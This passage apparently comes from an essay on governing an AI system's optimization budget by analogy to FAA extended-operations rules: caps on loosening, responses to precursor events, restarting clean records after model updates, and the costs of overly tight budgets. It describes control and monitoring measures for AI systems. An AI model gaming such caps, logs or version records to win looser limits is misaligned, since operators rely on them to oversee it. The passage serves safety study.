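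A cap of three bits limits how much loosening can multiply the risk, but it can't correct the starting estimate. If the initial risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, the gradual rule with a cap allows about an 8% risk over 13 years. The operator therefore has to choose a cap that keeps the cumulative risk within the tolerated level of harm, using a starting estimate they can defend without relying on future years being free of incidents.

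Extended operations have a cap of this kind. For flights beyond 180 minutes, the planned diversion time can't exceed the time for which the aircraft's cargo fire suppression is certified, less 15 minutes. Years of perfect engine performance don't raise the cap, because engine reliability doesn't affect how long the fire suppression lasts.

One objection to a cap is that any number may look arbitrary, and later evidence may justify a higher one. An operator can treat raising the cap as a new decision, judged against the amount of harm it originally chose to tolerate. Before the FAA went beyond its general 180-minute limit, more than 50 representatives of airlines, manufacturers, pilots, regulators and accident families spent two years on a proposal, which the agency then opened to public comment. But an operator that already plans to raise the cap after a clean record has to use the planned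 maximum when it calculates risk.

### Tightening on precursors

It makes sense to tighten an AI system's optimization budget within days of a warning sign but to loosen it over months of clean operation, because a single warning sign can be much stronger evidence than another period without incident. In aviation, for example, one cracked blade may reveal a serious fault, while one more uneventful flight reveals very little. An unnecessary restriction also usually does damage that the operator can reverse, whereas the harm from restricting too late may be permanent.

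But tightening automatically at every alarm would punish bad luck. The FAA illustrates this with two fleets of twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day, under a limit of 0.01 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft can have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below the limit. In a fleet of ten, a single shutdown puts the airline over the limit for a year.

Suppose both fleets have engines twice as reliable as the limit requires. The small fleet still has a 31% chance of exceeding the limit in a given year, while the large one has a 3% chance. A rule that withdrew permission automatically would mostly penalize the small airline for its size.

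The FAA's solution is to require any airline whose in-flight shutdown (IFSD) rate exceeds a set threshold to look for common causes and report its findings within 30 days. The agency says it won't revoke an approval "solely because of a high IFSD rate". But if it finds a systemic problem in the airline's procedures, it may reduce the permitted diversion time or withdraw the approval until the airline fixes the problem.

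After a serious precursor, an AI operator could also immediately return the system to its previous, lower budget for the affected kind of task while staff investigate under a deadline. If the cause was a faulty monitor, they restore the higher budget at once, because the evidence that justified it is still valid. If they find a real weakness or can't explain the event, they keep the lower budget until they have new evidence for raising it.

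If a team loses its permissions after every near miss, it has a reason not to report them and may start to classify them as something else. Automatic logging helps, as does a rule that treats an unreported near miss more severely than a reported one.

Falling precursor counts call for more caution than rising ones. Developers of self-driving cars publish how often human drivers take over from the software. Zhao and colleagues find that projecting this trend is useful for planning, but they argue against basing safety decisions on it. Takeovers depend partly on when the test driver chooses to intervene, so the count can fall because drivers have come to trust the software more. Engine shutdowns are a better basis for loosening because they are defined more strictly and their connection to the harm is better understood.

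### Restarting when the system changes

A new model's clean record has to start again, so the operator needs logs that separate versions. Salako and Muhammad describe logs that tag each decision with the software version and the driving conditions, so an assessor can count only the decisions that match the system under review.

Developers update AI systems often, which limits the record any one version can build up. Confidence bootstrapping suggests that this is less of a problem than it seems, at least when the operator has good prior evidence. Suppose each version lasts 12 weeks and use is constant. With c = 0.8 and a 90% target, three clean weeks support the remaining nine at the same budget. An operator who wants to add one bit to the budget would have to wait nearly five weeks.

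A full restart also throws away relevant evidence. The FAA lets a manufacturer replace part of the 250,000 engine-hours with experience from another aircraft, but the new aircraft must still supply a significant portion. Bishop and colleagues suggest that an assessor could count the old record in full if the developer convincingly shows that a change doesn't reduce safety. The developer may be able to show this for a small correction to a payment tool. It is much harder to show for a newly trained model, so the restart should be the default and the developer should have to argue for counting any of the old record.

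### The cost of a budget that is too tight

These safeguards all make loosening harder, and people lose out while they wait for it. Under the 60-minute rule, twin-engine aircraft often had to take longer routes over the ocean, using more time and fuel. A tight optimization budget might similarly cause a medical assistant to miss a better treatment plan or a coding agent to leave a security flaw unrepaired.

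The value of a few extra bits depends on the task. A quantilizer with three bits draws from the top eighth of base actions, so its average action is at about the 94th percentile. Three more bits raise the average to the 99th percentile and may multiply the risk of harm by eight. For routine work, the improvement may be barely noticeable. In a search for a new drug, it could matter a great deal, because one exceptional candidate can be worth more than a thousand good ones.

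People may also bypass a system that is too restricted. Suppose an approved assistant has a yearly harm risk of 1 in 10,000 and an unrestricted alternative has a risk of 1 in 100, with each risk proportional to the share of work the system handles. If 5% of the work moves to the alternative, the combined risk is about 6 in 10,000. Giving the approved assistant two more bits at most quadruples its risk, to 4 in 10,000. If that keeps everyone on the approved system, the looser budget is safer overall whenever more than about 3% of the work would otherwise have moved.

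The argument that people would otherwise go elsewhere is easy to abuse, because it can justify almost any loosening. An operator who relies on it should measure how much work has moved and check whether the looser budget brings it back. If most people left because the approved assistant was slow or awkward to use, loosening the budget would add risk without solving the problem.
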